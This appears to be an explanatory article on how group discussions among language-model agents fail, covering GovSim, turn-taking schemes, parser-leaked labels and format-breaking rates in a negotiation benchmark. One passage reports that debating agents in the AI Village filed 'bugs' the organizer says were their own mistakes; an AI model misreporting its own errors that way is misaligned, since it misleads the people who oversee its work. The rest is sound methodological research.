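# How group discussions among language models break down: turn-taking errors, copied messages, leaked prompt labels and repetition

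## What is a group discussion among language models, and how does it break down?

A group discussion among language models is a simulation in which several participants played by language models write messages to one another. Researchers use these discussions to test whether the participants can share a resource, settle a dispute or agree on a plan, and they usually judge the result by what the participants do afterwards. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used example, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which five simulated fishermen share a lake and talk after each month's catch.

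A group discussion among language models can break down in ways that have little to do with its topic. One model may copy another's message or include a label from its prompt, or the whole group may end up writing the same sentence over and over. These failures are easier to understand once you know how simple the software behind the conversation is.

### How a program stages a conversation

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model is a neural network that learns from vast quantities of text to predict the next token in a sequence. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the text that a program gives the model is the prompt. *AGENTGROUPCHAT* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper about another simulated group chat, writes the prediction as $p(c_i \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}; \theta)$, the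 probability that token $c_i$ comes next, given every token before it and the model's trained parameters $\theta$. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that means "stop". Each new token therefore depends on the whole prompt and the reply so far.

A setting known as temperature governs the picking. The model gives each candidate token a score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

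$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature $T = 1$ and an 88% chance at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%. GovSim uses greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. Piatti and colleagues chose this method so that others could reproduce their runs. They acknowledge that some randomness remains, because neither the software that runs the models nor the companies' online services guarantee identical output.

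Developers train chat models on text divided into blocks, each with a role. The system block holds standing instructions, the user block holds what somebody sends to the model, and the assistant block holds the model's own replies. This format suits a conversation between one person and one model, but it fits a discussion among five participants poorly. Each participant has four other speakers to follow, and perhaps an announcer. Their messages usually all go into the user block as plain text, where only the name in front of each message shows who is speaking.

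An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly with the same name, role and memory, so that it acts as one participant. Several agents can share one model. In the standard version of GovSim, one model plays all five fishermen, each with its own prompt. The orchestrator is the program that builds the prompts, reads the outputs and decides what happens next. Reid and colleagues use that word for an agent that hands out work to other agents, but in GovSim the orchestrator is ordinary code. The transcript is the record of messages so far.

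When Jack's turn comes, the orchestrator pastes the transcript into a prompt, tells the model that it is Jack, and collects the continuation. The model does not follow the discussion as Jack between turns. Later speakers therefore receive any stray line in the transcript as part of the conversation, and they never receive a message that the orchestrator drops. Reid and colleagues use "plan" to describe output that one would associate with planning if a human had produced it, without implying a human-like mechanism. Words such as "says" and "agrees" need the same caution when applied to agents.

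### One month on the lake

The five agents are John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. All are told that the lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, that a ton earns a thousand dollars, and that each fisherman wants to optimise their income over many months. Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to avoid nudging the models towards either cooperation or greed. A run lasts at most twelve months.

Each month begins with the harvest. Every agent gets a prompt with the rules, the date, its own memories and a question about how many tons it will catch. The agent must give its final number after the word "Answer:". No agent sees the others' choices, and the orchestrator carries them all out at once. If the choices total more than the lake contains, the orchestrator hands out the fish unit by unit at random until the lake is empty.

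Then the mayor announces how much each agent caught. The mayor is not an agent; the orchestrator generates his lines from the catches without using a model. The agents then discuss the month in open-ended language, and can negotiate, complain or propose a limit. Afterwards, each agent receives the full conversation again, with an instruction to write down, in a full sentence and from its own perspective, anything it needs to remember for its planning. These notes are added to its memories. The published example of the harvest prompt has a section for memories but none for the transcript, so the January discussion influences the February catch through each agent's own notes.

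At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a recent extension of the fishery, gives the rule as a single equation. With the capacity fixed at 100 tons it reads

$$S_{t+1} = \min\Big(100,\; 2\max\Big[0,\; S_t - \sum_i r_{it}\Big]\Big),$$

where $S_t$ is the stock before the harvest and $r_{it}$ is the catch of agent $i$. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything more.

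If five agents each take 10 tons of fish a month from a lake that holds 100, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and double to 80 by the second month. Taking another 60 tons leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons from a lake that has only 40, and the fishery collapses.

### The prompt for a discussion turn

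Each turn is one message by one agent. The prompt for it begins with the rules, a place (a restaurant), a date at the end of the month and the agent's memories. It then has a line placing the five in a group chat, followed by the transcript, which starts with the mayor's report. The model must write what the agent would say next and is instructed to "Ensure the conversation flows naturally and avoids repetition." The agent must also decide whether its response ends the conversation and, if not, who speaks next.

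The prompt ends with three fields for the agent to fill in. "Response:" takes the message, "Conversation conclusion by me:" takes a yes or a no, and "Next speaker:" takes a name. The other agents should see only the message. The other two fields are for the orchestrator, which has to separate them from the message before it updates the transcript.

The form is needed because five speakers can talk in many orders. GovSim borrows much of its agent design from an earlier framework, Generative Agents, which handled only one-on-one conversations, where the next speaker is always the other agent. Piatti and colleagues extended it so that an agent asked a direct question would answer it, while any agent could respond to a general remark. The drawback is that a model now has to write both speech and instructions to a computer program in the same text.

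### What GovSim measures

Piatti and colleagues score each run on several measures, three of which matter most here. Survival time is the last month in which the stock is still above the collapse level. With $h(t)$ for the stock in month $t$ and $C = 5$,

$$m = \max\{t : h(t) > C\}.$$

Survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve months:

$$q = \frac{\#\{m = 12\}}{\#\text{runs}}.$$

Over-usage is the share of individual catches that exceed a sustainable amount $f(t)$:

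$$o = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \mathbb{1}\big(r_t^i > f(t)\big)}{n\,m}.$$

Here $r_t^i$ is the catch of agent $i$ in month $t$, $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of agents.

There is a wrinkle in $f(t)$. The paper defines it as the largest $x$ for which $g\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)$, where $g = 2$ is the growth factor. For a full lake that gives 50 tons, which is a limit for the whole group, yet the formula for over-usage compares it with the catch of a single agent. Taken literally, Luke could pull 45 tons out of a full lake without over-using it. The sensible reading is a limit per agent, 10 tons at a full lake and 8 at a stock of 80. (Piatti and colleagues use $f(t)$ this way themselves, in a prompt about what happens if everyone takes more than it.)

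On that reading, the group that asked for 12 tons each survives three months with an over-usage of 100% if the last fish are split about evenly. But over-usage counts individual catches, including harmless ones. If Luke takes 15 tons from a full lake while the others take 8 each, the total is 47 and the lake refills completely, but one catch in five still counts as over-use.

The remaining measures cover the agents' total gain, how efficiently they use the lake, and how equal their catches are. Any of these can serve as a cooperation score. All of them are calculated from the stock and the catches, not from anything written in the discussion.

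### Three ways for the talk to fail

The following invented discussion takes place after the first month, in which everyone caught 12 tons. Kate opens with "We took 60 tons and 40 are left, so next month starts with 80. I propose 8 tons each." Jack speaks next and repeats her message word for word. Emma writes, "Eight works for me. Conversation conclusion by me: no. Next speaker: Luke." Luke writes "Let's keep the lake healthy for everyone" four times in a row. John then sends the same sentence, as do Kate and every speaker after her, until the orchestrator stops the discussion at its message limit.

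Jack's message is a copied turn: it reproduces all or nearly all of an earlier message and adds nothing. Emma's contains formatting leakage, which is text intended for the orchestrator that appears in a message to the other agents. Her first sentence is a good contribution, and the leak affects only what follows it. From Luke onwards the discussion shows degenerate repetition, in which text repeats, within one message or across several, until nobody says anything new. A group can recover from a single copied turn, but degenerate repetition is a persistent state of the conversation. Reid and colleagues list a similar problem, conversational loops, among the ways communication between agents fails.

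Copied turns also occur in published transcripts. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran GovSim and added a scenario in which five housemates have to take out trash before it overwhelms the house. In one discussion, with DeepSeek-V3 in all five roles, the housemates have fallen short of their agreed minimum of 15 units each. Emma, who took out 14, suggests lowering the minimum to 12 or rotating who does extra each month. Jack then repeats Emma's message almost word for word. He changes the number to 10 and adds a promise to do better next month, which is nearly a copy of one Kate made two messages earlier. Luke sends Jack's message with 8 in place of 10. The landlord had already read out both the 10 and the 8.

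This copying did limited damage. John then combined the lower minimum with the rotation, Kate volunteered for the first extra load, and Emma accepted. In their caption, Curvo and colleagues describe agents who discuss a problem and agree on a solution. That is a fair account of how the exchange ends, but they do not mention the repetition.

### Agreement and quotation

Jack and Luke's wording suggests that they weren't simply agreeing with Emma. People in meetings often second a proposal in the proposer's own words, but they refer to it as already made. Jack and Luke each introduce the 12-unit minimum with "Maybe we should consider", as if nobody had yet thought of it. Someone tallying proposals in this transcript would count Emma's proposal three times.

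Similar wording alone does not make a message a failure. If all five fishermen write "I will take 8 tons", the sentences are identical, but each one gives the group a commitment from one more person. A message is a failure if it adds nothing to the discussion, such as a commitment, a figure, a reason or an objection. In another discussion that Curvo and colleagues print, John, played by DeepSeek-V3, and Luke, played by the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, both finish with "What do you all think?" Luke may have picked up the phrase from John, or the two models may share a habit, but Luke still contributes by explaining why he caught 20 tons and offering to stick to 10.

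Deliberate quotation is easier to tell apart from copying. If Emma writes that Kate proposed 8 tons each but that she herself would prefer 7, she repeats Kate's words, attributes them to Kate and responds to them. An agent could also name the next speaker in an ordinary sentence, such as "Luke should go next, he caught the most". This isn't leakage, because the sentence is meant for the group. The mayor's monthly report isn't degenerate repetition either, because the catches it lists are new each time, even though the wording hardly varies.

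None of the three terms covers empty agreement, in which agents may each accept the first proposal without weighing it, even though they write fresh and fluent sentences. Reid and colleagues discuss this as conformity bias and warn that it produces a false consensus. It leaves no obvious mark on the text, so a transcript free of mechanical failures may still contain a lot of it.

### What researchers read from the outcome

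These failures matter not only to programmers, because researchers draw conclusions from the discussions. The simulated philosophers in Gu and colleagues' group chat commonly agreed that AI could benefit society within judicious limits, and the researchers described this as emergent behavior, meaning that it arose from interaction among the characters. In 2026, Rehm ran the fishery with eight newer models, added a procedure for agents to write laws and vote on them, and used the community's survival to measure whether self-government helps. Piatti and colleagues compared GovSim runs with and without discussion and concluded that communication is critical to cooperation.

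They also had GPT-4-turbo sort the text of every utterance into one of eight categories, such as proposing a solution, seeking consensus or expressing disagreement. A human annotator checked 100 of the utterances and agreed with the model's label 72% of the time. But none of the categories is for a message that is broken or only repeats another one, so Jack's copy of Kate's proposal would probably be labeled as proposing a solution.

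Reid and colleagues hold that anyone who tests a system of agents should ask whether the test measures what it claims to measure. This question applies to both low and high scores in GovSim. Curvo and colleagues point out that the models that survived only one or two months over-fished in the first month, mainly because the rules don't let agents communicate before the first harvest. Their low scores reflect a decision that each agent made alone. At the high end, five agents who each take 10 tons a month out of habit, and who fill every discussion with the same sentence about a healthy lake, would survive all twelve months with zero over-usage, as would five agents who had argued their way to that limit.

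## How is the next speaker chosen, and where does that go wrong?

People talking in a group rarely need a chairman to choose the next speaker, but a group of agents always needs a rule for this, because an agent does nothing until the orchestrator calls the model on its behalf. If the rule, called the turn allocation, is poor, it can leave questions unanswered or shut agents out of the discussion, even if no agent copies a message or leaks a label.

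### How people take turns

In 1974 Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, set out the rules that they had found in audio recordings of natural talk. Speakers change at what they call a transition-relevance place, a point where a sentence, a phrase or even a single word could count as complete. At each such point, three rules apply in order:

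1. If the current speaker has selected somebody, for instance by asking Kate a question, Kate has the right and the duty to speak next, and nobody else does.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on, but need not.

If the speaker goes on, the rules apply again at the next such point, until somebody else takes over. The order of the rules keeps two people from having equal claims to the same turn. For example, if Emma asks Luke a question, John has to wait even if he is eager to speak.

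The next speaker varies, but not at random. The current speaker tends to select whoever spoke just before, which lets people check at once whether they heard and understood each other. Sacks and colleagues also point out that a conversation rarely ends just after one person selects another to speak. Other kinds of talk have other rules. A debate, for example, fixes the order and length of turns in advance.

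In speech, a listener can also start talking partway through someone else's turn. For *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak* (Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter, 2024), 118 people listened to recorded turns and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever a response seemed possible. Language models struggled to find the same places from the words alone. Agents in a written discussion don't face this task, because each gets a turn only after the previous message is complete, but this also means they can't interrupt each other.

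### Rotation and moderators

The simplest scheme for agents is a fixed rotation. Every agent gets to speak, and the orchestrator doesn't need a model to choose who goes next, but the order doesn't depend on what anyone has said. If John asks Luke a question and the order is John, Kate, Jack, Emma, Luke, three other agents write messages before Luke can answer. Each agent must also write a message on its turn, even if it has nothing to add.

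A moderator can choose the next speaker after each message, so agents don't have to wait for a fixed turn. In AutoGen, a platform for groups of agents, the moderator is a language model that reads the conversation so far and picks who speaks next. The group then depends on one model's judgement, and an agent the moderator overlooks has no way to ask for a turn.

### Nomination by the speaker

In GovSim, the agent that has just spoken chooses the next speaker by entering a name after "Next speaker:". This resembles the first human rule, except that in conversation, asking Luke a question also selects him to speak next. GovSim puts the selection in a separate field from the message, so the two can disagree. If Kate writes "Luke, why did you take 15 tons?" but enters Emma's name, the orchestrator calls Emma, and Luke can't answer until an agent nominates him.

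The model writes the next speaker's name as ordinary text, so it could name itself or someone who isn't taking part. Naming itself isn't necessarily an error, since human speakers may also continue, but several such turns in a row turn a discussion into a monologue. If it names someone outside the discussion, the orchestrator needs a fallback, such as asking again or picking an agent at random. That fallback then helps determine who speaks, so it can change who gets to object to a proposal.

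Kate and Jack could also pass the turn back and forth. People do this too, but others can join in when someone speaks without choosing who goes next. When each speaker must name the next, John, Emma and Luke stay silent until Kate or Jack names one of them. In a ten-message discussion, the pair might write five messages each. A limit that only the two of them had discussed could still guide everyone's catch the following month through the agents' notes.

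When a discussion ends also depends on the form. If the first speaker proposes 8 tons each and answers yes to "Conversation conclusion by me:", the discussion ends before anyone can respond. If every agent answers no, it continues to the message limit, perhaps with near-identical messages. An agent can also ask Luke a question and close the discussion in the same output, though people rarely stop right after asking a question.

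### Self-selection by a stated wish to speak

Another approach lets agents bid for the turn. In the group chat module of Swarms, a software framework for agents, every agent privately rates how much it wants to reply. The program adjusts the ratings for how recently each agent has spoken and gives the turn to the agent with the highest rating above a threshold. This imitates the second human rule, except that the turn goes to the highest rating instead of the earliest start. The rating is only a number that the model produces on request, and an agent that habitually gives high ratings can take over the discussion. If no agent reaches the threshold, the program needs some other way to continue or stop.

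Wei, Shuster and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Party Chat*, tested letting each agent decide separately whether to speak. They collected 10,917 conversations among groups of three people playing fantasy characters, and trained a model to produce either a character's next message or a marker for silence. Several characters might choose to speak at once, or none might. For the test, the researchers broke ties in favor of the character with the lowest probability of silence. This method picked the actual next speaker at most 36.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a random guess. Models that named the next speaker directly reached 49% to 54%. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to errors accumulating across three separate judgements. Their models were small by current standards, but larger models that decide separately would face the same coordination problem.

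### The murder-mystery experiment

In *Who Speaks Next?*, Nonomura and Mori (2024) built all three human turn-taking rules into a group of agents. Before every message, each agent writes a private thought, rates its importance from 0 to 9, and chooses to speak or listen. Among the agents that chose to speak, the one with the highest rating gets the turn. If all choose to listen, the previous speaker continues.

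A language model checks each message for a question, request or other remark that calls for a reply, and identifies the agent being addressed. If it finds one, that agent speaks next regardless of the ratings, with a note in its prompt that its message should be a response.

Four agents played the characters in a commercial murder-mystery game, where players must share clues and may have secrets to protect. The researchers compared the full system with two simpler schemes. One gave every agent a turn in each round, in random order, and the other used the ratings without the question check. Each scheme produced 50 discussions of ten messages. GPT-4 counted the messages that disrupted the dialogue, for instance by ignoring a question, changing the topic without explanation or repeating an earlier remark.

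Under both simpler schemes, the count ranged from one to eight messages in ten. With the question check, it clustered around one, a significant improvement over both schemes ($p < 0.001$).

In the published examples with random order, three agents in a row questioned a character called Takeshi before he could answer. With ratings alone, Kozue wrote five consecutive messages, all of them questions. She later asked Takeshi what he had talked about with the victim, then asked again in identical words. Takeshi had no chance to answer in between, so the turn allocation at least partly caused the repetition, although the second message looks like a copied turn when read on its own.

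In this experiment, the question check changes both the speaker and the prompt, so some of the gain may come from the request for a response added to the prompt rather than from the choice of speaker. Ignored questions also count as disruptions, which favors a system built to get questions answered. In the human evaluation, the full system scored about 8 points for sharing and combining clues and the others scored about 4, but Nonomura and Mori did the scoring themselves. GPT-4's ratings for coherence showed no significant difference between the full system and random order ($p = 0.084$). Nonomura and Mori suggest that random order at least guarantees everyone a later chance to answer.

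About 40 ignored questions remained even with the check. Some replies answered only part of a question, and others seemed to avoid the subject. When Takeshi brought up a lipstick that Yukiko's character had to keep secret, Yukiko began to talk about a ring. The researchers suggest that this may be strategy, though they can't rule out that the model lost track of the conversation. The distinction also matters in a fishery game. Researchers can learn something about the agent's behavior if Luke gets the turn and avoids a question about his 15 tons, but if he never gets the turn, his silence is only a result of how the software works.

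### Predicting who speaks next

A moderator has to read the conversation so far and name the next speaker, which looks like a prediction problem. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT models on this prediction using chat logs of human groups. It separated turn-allocation cases, where the latest message addresses one person, from self-selection cases, where it addresses everyone. The models received the participants' names and the last five messages. A random guess would be right 12.7% of the time.

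| Model | Turn-allocation | Self-selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 24.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 63.3% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning before the answer | 63.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-3.5, with further training on the chat logs | 37.8% | 15.6% |

The test contained equal numbers of the two cases, but about 95% of messages in the original logs addressed everyone. At that mix, GPT-4o's overall accuracy would be only about 15%. Liu and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 to answer "anyone" in self-selection cases, and its accuracy rose to 85.3% there and 76.5% in the turn-allocation cases. An answer of "anyone" is useful for an orchestrator because it identifies messages that leave the choice open, but it doesn't determine who should speak.

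Liu and colleagues explain the poor self-selection results by arguing that the earlier talk doesn't determine who speaks next. A person may come in because of a private memory, an interest in the subject or an objection, and the others learn the reason only when they hear the message. Wei and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their best model identified the speaker 54.4% of the time from the earlier conversation alone, but 85.0% when it also had the new message.

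The results of a more recent study seem more hopeful. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) used ten recordings from the AMI corpus, in which four people play a design team holding meetings. Models could name more than one candidate, so the researchers used an F1 score, which rewards naming the actual speaker and penalizes wrong candidates. Random selection scores 25, the best model trained specifically for the task scored 40.3, and Qwen3-14B, a general language model given only text, scored 51.1.

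On two of the meetings, Qwen3-14B also did significantly better than people, who scored 60.1 with video and sound. Fukuda and colleagues caution that their twelve participants were not native English speakers. The participants also had to remember the earlier conversation, while the model had it written out.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues supplied five messages of context, whereas Qwen3-14B kept improving as its context grew to 40 utterances. The meetings also had set roles, including a project manager, which makes some speakers easier to predict. Fukuda and colleagues didn't report self-selection cases separately, so we can't tell from their scores how well the models handled them.

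They also scored next-speaker predictions only where the speaker had actually changed. Predicting whether the speaker would change was a separate task. The people did better on that task, with 75.0% correct across the two meetings, compared with 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received video and sound as well as text.

Even perfect prediction of human meetings wouldn't settle who should speak next in a simulation. People in a recorded meeting usually had a reason to speak when they did, but in GovSim, Luke has no objection prepared before his turn, because the model generates his message only after the orchestrator selects him. The most likely speaker may also be a poor choice. If Kate and Jack have dominated the discussion, a good predictor will probably pick one of them again, even though the group may need to hear from Luke, who took the most fish.

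Liu and colleagues therefore had their agents generate private thoughts throughout a conversation and speak when a thought scored highly enough on criteria such as relevance. More than 82% of the time, human judges preferred these conversations to ones that used next-speaker prediction and fixed character descriptions. The two setups differed in what the agents wrote as well as when they spoke, so the improvement can't be attributed to turn-taking alone.

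### Missing a turn in a timed debate

A fixed speaking order doesn't help if an agent misses its turn. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* describes this happening in the AI Village, where agents with their own computers share a group chat. The agents completed ten debates over several days, but they often missed their speaking slots because they were confused about the timing or still busy on their computers. Time limits of 30 seconds also led to forfeited speeches. The debates probably took place in early September 2025, an estimate made by counting back from the dated kickoff message in AI Digest's *Discuss, debate, and act on your views* (2026).

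Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary this account comes from, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The summary quotes time-stamped messages in which the organizer tells the agents to stop writing Google Docs and return to the chat, and reminds them that most of the "bugs" they had reported were their own mistakes. The organizer doesn't mention a missed speech in any of the quoted messages, so the summary is the only source for the forfeits.

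The reported failure is still plausible for agents that work at their own pace in a timed discussion. GovSim's discussions aren't timed, and its agents have nothing else to do during them. In a timed debate, a missing message could mean that an agent had no argument or that it was busy in another window, and researchers could tell which only from a log of its activity.

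## Why do prompt labels appear in what agents say?

In GovSim, an agent writes its message and its choice of next speaker in the same output, and the orchestrator has to separate the two. If it fails, the other agents receive "Next speaker: Luke" as part of the message. These leaks usually start when a model departs from the requested format, but they reach the discussion only if the orchestrator doesn't remove the label.

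### From the output to the transcript

Suppose it is Kate's turn and the model writes "Response: I propose 8 tons each. Conversation conclusion by me: no. Next speaker: Luke." The part of the orchestrator that separates these fields is called the parser. It searches for exact strings of characters and has no other way of telling speech from instructions. A simple parser for this form could work as follows:

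1. Find "Response:" and discard it, along with anything before it.
2. Find "Conversation conclusion by me:" and keep the text before it as the message.
3. Read the yes or no that follows.
4. Find "Next speaker:" and check the name after it against the list of participants.
5. Add Kate's name and message to the transcript, then call the model as Luke.

The programmer also has to decide what happens if a label isn't there. Suppose that without "Response:" the message starts at the beginning of the output, and without "Conversation conclusion by me:" it runs to the end. Small changes to Kate's output then have very different effects:

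| Change in the output | Kate's message in the transcript | Next speaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | I propose 8 tons each. | Luke |
| "Conversation conclusions by me:" (misspelled) | I propose 8 tons each. Conversation conclusions by me: no. Next speaker: Luke. | Luke |
| "Response:" repeated | Response: I propose 8 tons each. | Luke |
| All labels in bold | `** I propose 8 tons each. **` | `** Luke`, who isn't on the list |
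| All labels translated into Japanese | The whole output, with its Japanese labels | Nobody |
| "Response:" missing | I propose 8 tons each. | Luke |
| "Conversation conclusion by me:" missing | I propose 8 tons each. Next speaker: Luke. | Luke |

Models usually mark a bold label with two asterisks on each side. The parser still finds "Response:" between them but leaves the asterisks behind. If the model puts the colon after the closing asterisks, the parser doesn't find the label at all.

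A stricter parser could reject any output that breaks the format. No label would leak, but Kate's proposal would disappear unless the orchestrator called the model again. The same misspelling can therefore produce a leak in one simulation and a silent agent in another. Piatti and colleagues print the form in their description of the agents and prompts, but they don't explain there what the program does with an output that breaks it.

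Translating the prompt also complicates parsing, because the parser has to look for whichever labels the translated prompt requests. Curvo and colleagues ran the fishery with instructions they had translated into Japanese with the translation service DeepL. DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for twelve months and GPT-4o for eleven, so the program could evidently read their catches. But the agents give their catches in a separate output, so we can't tell from these results whether the program also read the discussion forms correctly.

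### Why models depart from the format

A language model continues the text it receives, and GovSim's prompt contains two similar patterns. Lines in both the transcript and the form have a colon in the middle, with a name and a message around it in the transcript, and a label and a space to fill in around it in the form. "Next speaker: Luke" therefore looks like a remark by a participant called "Next speaker", and a model can easily continue the pattern in the wrong place.

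Models also bring formatting habits from their training. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, reran a negotiation benchmark that requires agents to put their public messages in answer tags, labels in angle brackets that mark where a piece of text starts and ends. In some failed games, the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the word "ANSWER" in bold instead. The researchers also found invented tags, including one named "SUGGESTION". A human reader could have understood either format, but the program couldn't extract the proposed deal.

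Sometimes the model fills in the form correctly and then keeps writing. A chat model normally ends its reply with a stop token, and a programmer can also set a stop sequence, a string of characters that makes the software end the output. In GovSim's printed prompt, every line of the transcript begins with a dash, so a line break followed by a dash could serve as a stop sequence, though it would also cut off any agent that presented its proposal as a bulleted list. Without a stop sequence, a model that doesn't produce its stop token can continue until it reaches a length limit. García and colleagues had to stop Llama 2 13B by hand because it kept producing irrelevant text. One game with it used about 2,000 kilojoules of energy, compared with 800 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

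In a group discussion, the extra text may well be somebody else's turn. Training data includes plays, interviews and chat logs, where one person's line usually comes before another's, so a likely continuation of Kate's form is a line in which Luke accepts her proposal. If the parser takes everything after "Next speaker:" as a name, it gets Luke's name plus a sentence, which matches nobody on the list. If the model writes the extra line in the response field, Luke's acceptance enters the transcript as part of Kate's message before the orchestrator has called the model as Luke. An agent can also take on another's identity for a whole message, rather than adding a second speaker to its own.

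Reasoning models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The software normally removes it, but if it doesn't, the parser has to find the form in a much longer output. Luke's reasoning might include the sentence "Response: should be short, and shouldn't mention that I plan to take 15 tons." A parser that looks for the first "Response:" would start his message there and publish his plan.

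This kind of leak does more harm than a stray label. The other agents can react to information that would not have been in Luke's public message, so the discussion no longer tests how they negotiate with limited information. This can also happen with ordinary models if the prompt asks for private reasoning. In the negotiation benchmark, agents plan in a scratchpad that the prompt describes as secret, then write a short public answer. If the tags are missing or wrong, the other agents may receive the scratchpad too.

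### How one leak leads to another

Once a label is in the transcript, every later agent receives it as an example of how people in this discussion talk. Three turns in the fishery illustrate this, starting with Kate's proposal of 8 tons each.

On the first turn, Kate's output lacks the line about ending the conversation, so the parser can't find where her message ends. The transcript records her message as "I propose 8 tons each. Next speaker: Luke."

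On the second turn, Luke's prompt contains the usual form and Kate's message, which ends with a next-speaker label. The model fills in every field for Luke, but copies Kate's pattern in the response: "Eight tons works for me. Next speaker: Emma." It then repeats Emma's name in the proper field. The parser finds all its labels and cuts the text in the right place, but Luke's message still contains a leaked label. Fixing the error that caused Kate's leak wouldn't have prevented Luke's.

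By the third turn, both messages written by agents end with "Next speaker:" and a name, though the mayor's report doesn't. The model is now likely to end Emma's message the same way, even if she clearly states an objection to the limit. Luke's and Emma's outputs also contain the label twice. If the two names differ, a parser that reads the first name will call a different agent from one that reads the last.

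The temperature formula shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the model is about to finish a message and has only two candidate tokens, one that ends the message normally and one that begins a leaked label. With a clean transcript, the label's score is 3 points lower, and each leaked label in the transcript raises it by 2. At temperature 1, the chance of a leak after $k$ earlier leaks is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(3 - 2k)},$$

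which gives 5% with a clean transcript, 27% after one leak and 73% after two. Greedy decoding turns the gradual rise into a switch. With the same scores, the model never starts a leak on a clean transcript or after a single example, but it leaks every time after two. The scores are invented, but the feedback works the same way with any positive increase. And since one model plays all five agents in standard GovSim, a transcript that draws a leaked label from Luke will probably draw one from Emma too.

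Some designs limit how far a leaked label can spread. GovSim starts each month's discussion with a new report from the mayor, so last month's labels drop out of the transcript, although an agent could copy one into its notes. The negotiation prompt includes only a limited number of recent interactions, so it eventually excludes an old leak. Stray text can spread in more ways in the group chat that Gu and colleagues built, because the program feeds the output of each type of action into another as memory, partly to use fewer tokens. A malformed message there could affect a later plan even if no agent repeats it in the chat.

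This explanation of how leaked labels spread follows from the way models continue text, but the failure rates that García and colleagues published can't confirm it, because each model has a single figure for all its negotiations. That figure doesn't separate answers that followed a leak from answers that followed clean messages. A more direct test would be to give a model two transcripts that differ only in one leaked label and compare how often its next message contains a leaked label.

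### How often models break the format

In 2024, Gu and colleagues wrote that open models lagged well behind those available only through companies' online services, particularly in interpreting commands. The negotiation study quantified one part of that gap. In its game, six parties with private scores for each option negotiate five issues about a proposed sports complex, including its ecological impact and compensation for other cities. García and colleagues played ten games with each of ten models and measured what they call structure leakage.

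They count an answer as a structural leak if it meets any one of three conditions. The first, as printed, is that the full output differs from the public answer. The second is that the public answer contains a tag for the scratchpad or for the agent's private plan. The third is that the public answer lacks the tags that should enclose a proposed deal. The first condition must be inverted, because the full output includes the scratchpad and so always differs from a correctly formatted answer. Under the printed condition, GPT-4o Mini couldn't have scored 0%. If the two texts are identical, the parser has removed nothing and the other parties have received everything.

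The measure therefore covers more than leaks. An answer without deal tags may reveal nothing private. An answer that only comments on someone else's proposal would count as a structural leak, even though the prompt requires the tags only around deals that an agent suggests. The measure does not cover GovSim-style labels, because the benchmark has no next-speaker field.

García and colleagues also had GPT-4o Mini judge whether each answer revealed private information, which was the benchmark's original measure of leakage. The last column gives the share of answers that both measures flagged.

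| Model | Structural leaks | Private information, as judged by GPT-4o Mini | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 31.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.8% | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 43.1% | 63.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 51.8% | 25.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3 70B (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

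The tenth model, Llama 2 13B, has no leakage rate because it failed to complete 80% of its games. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not complete 60% of its games, so its high rate in the table understates how poorly it followed the format.

Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer produced malformed output much more often than the larger open models. Random sampling can't explain the difference, because García and colleagues corrected the benchmark's code to use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Size may not be the only reason, because the models also differ in age and training, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large GPT-4o Mini is.

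The last column shows that about nine in ten of DeepSeek-R1 7B's structural leaks also revealed private information, according to the judge, compared with about one in eight for Qwen 2.5 7B. García and colleagues explain that the judge checked for confidential scores and didn't count a published plan that contained none. DeepSeek-R1 7B is a reasoning model, so its high overlap may come from a failure to remove its reasoning from its messages, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

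A model can also break the format without leaking anything. The benchmark's code looked for deals in the wording of the public answer and ignored the deal tags, so it often couldn't interpret a clear proposal when an agent wrote "a loan of 200 dollars" instead of "option A2". García and colleagues treated this as a bug and reported corrected scores.

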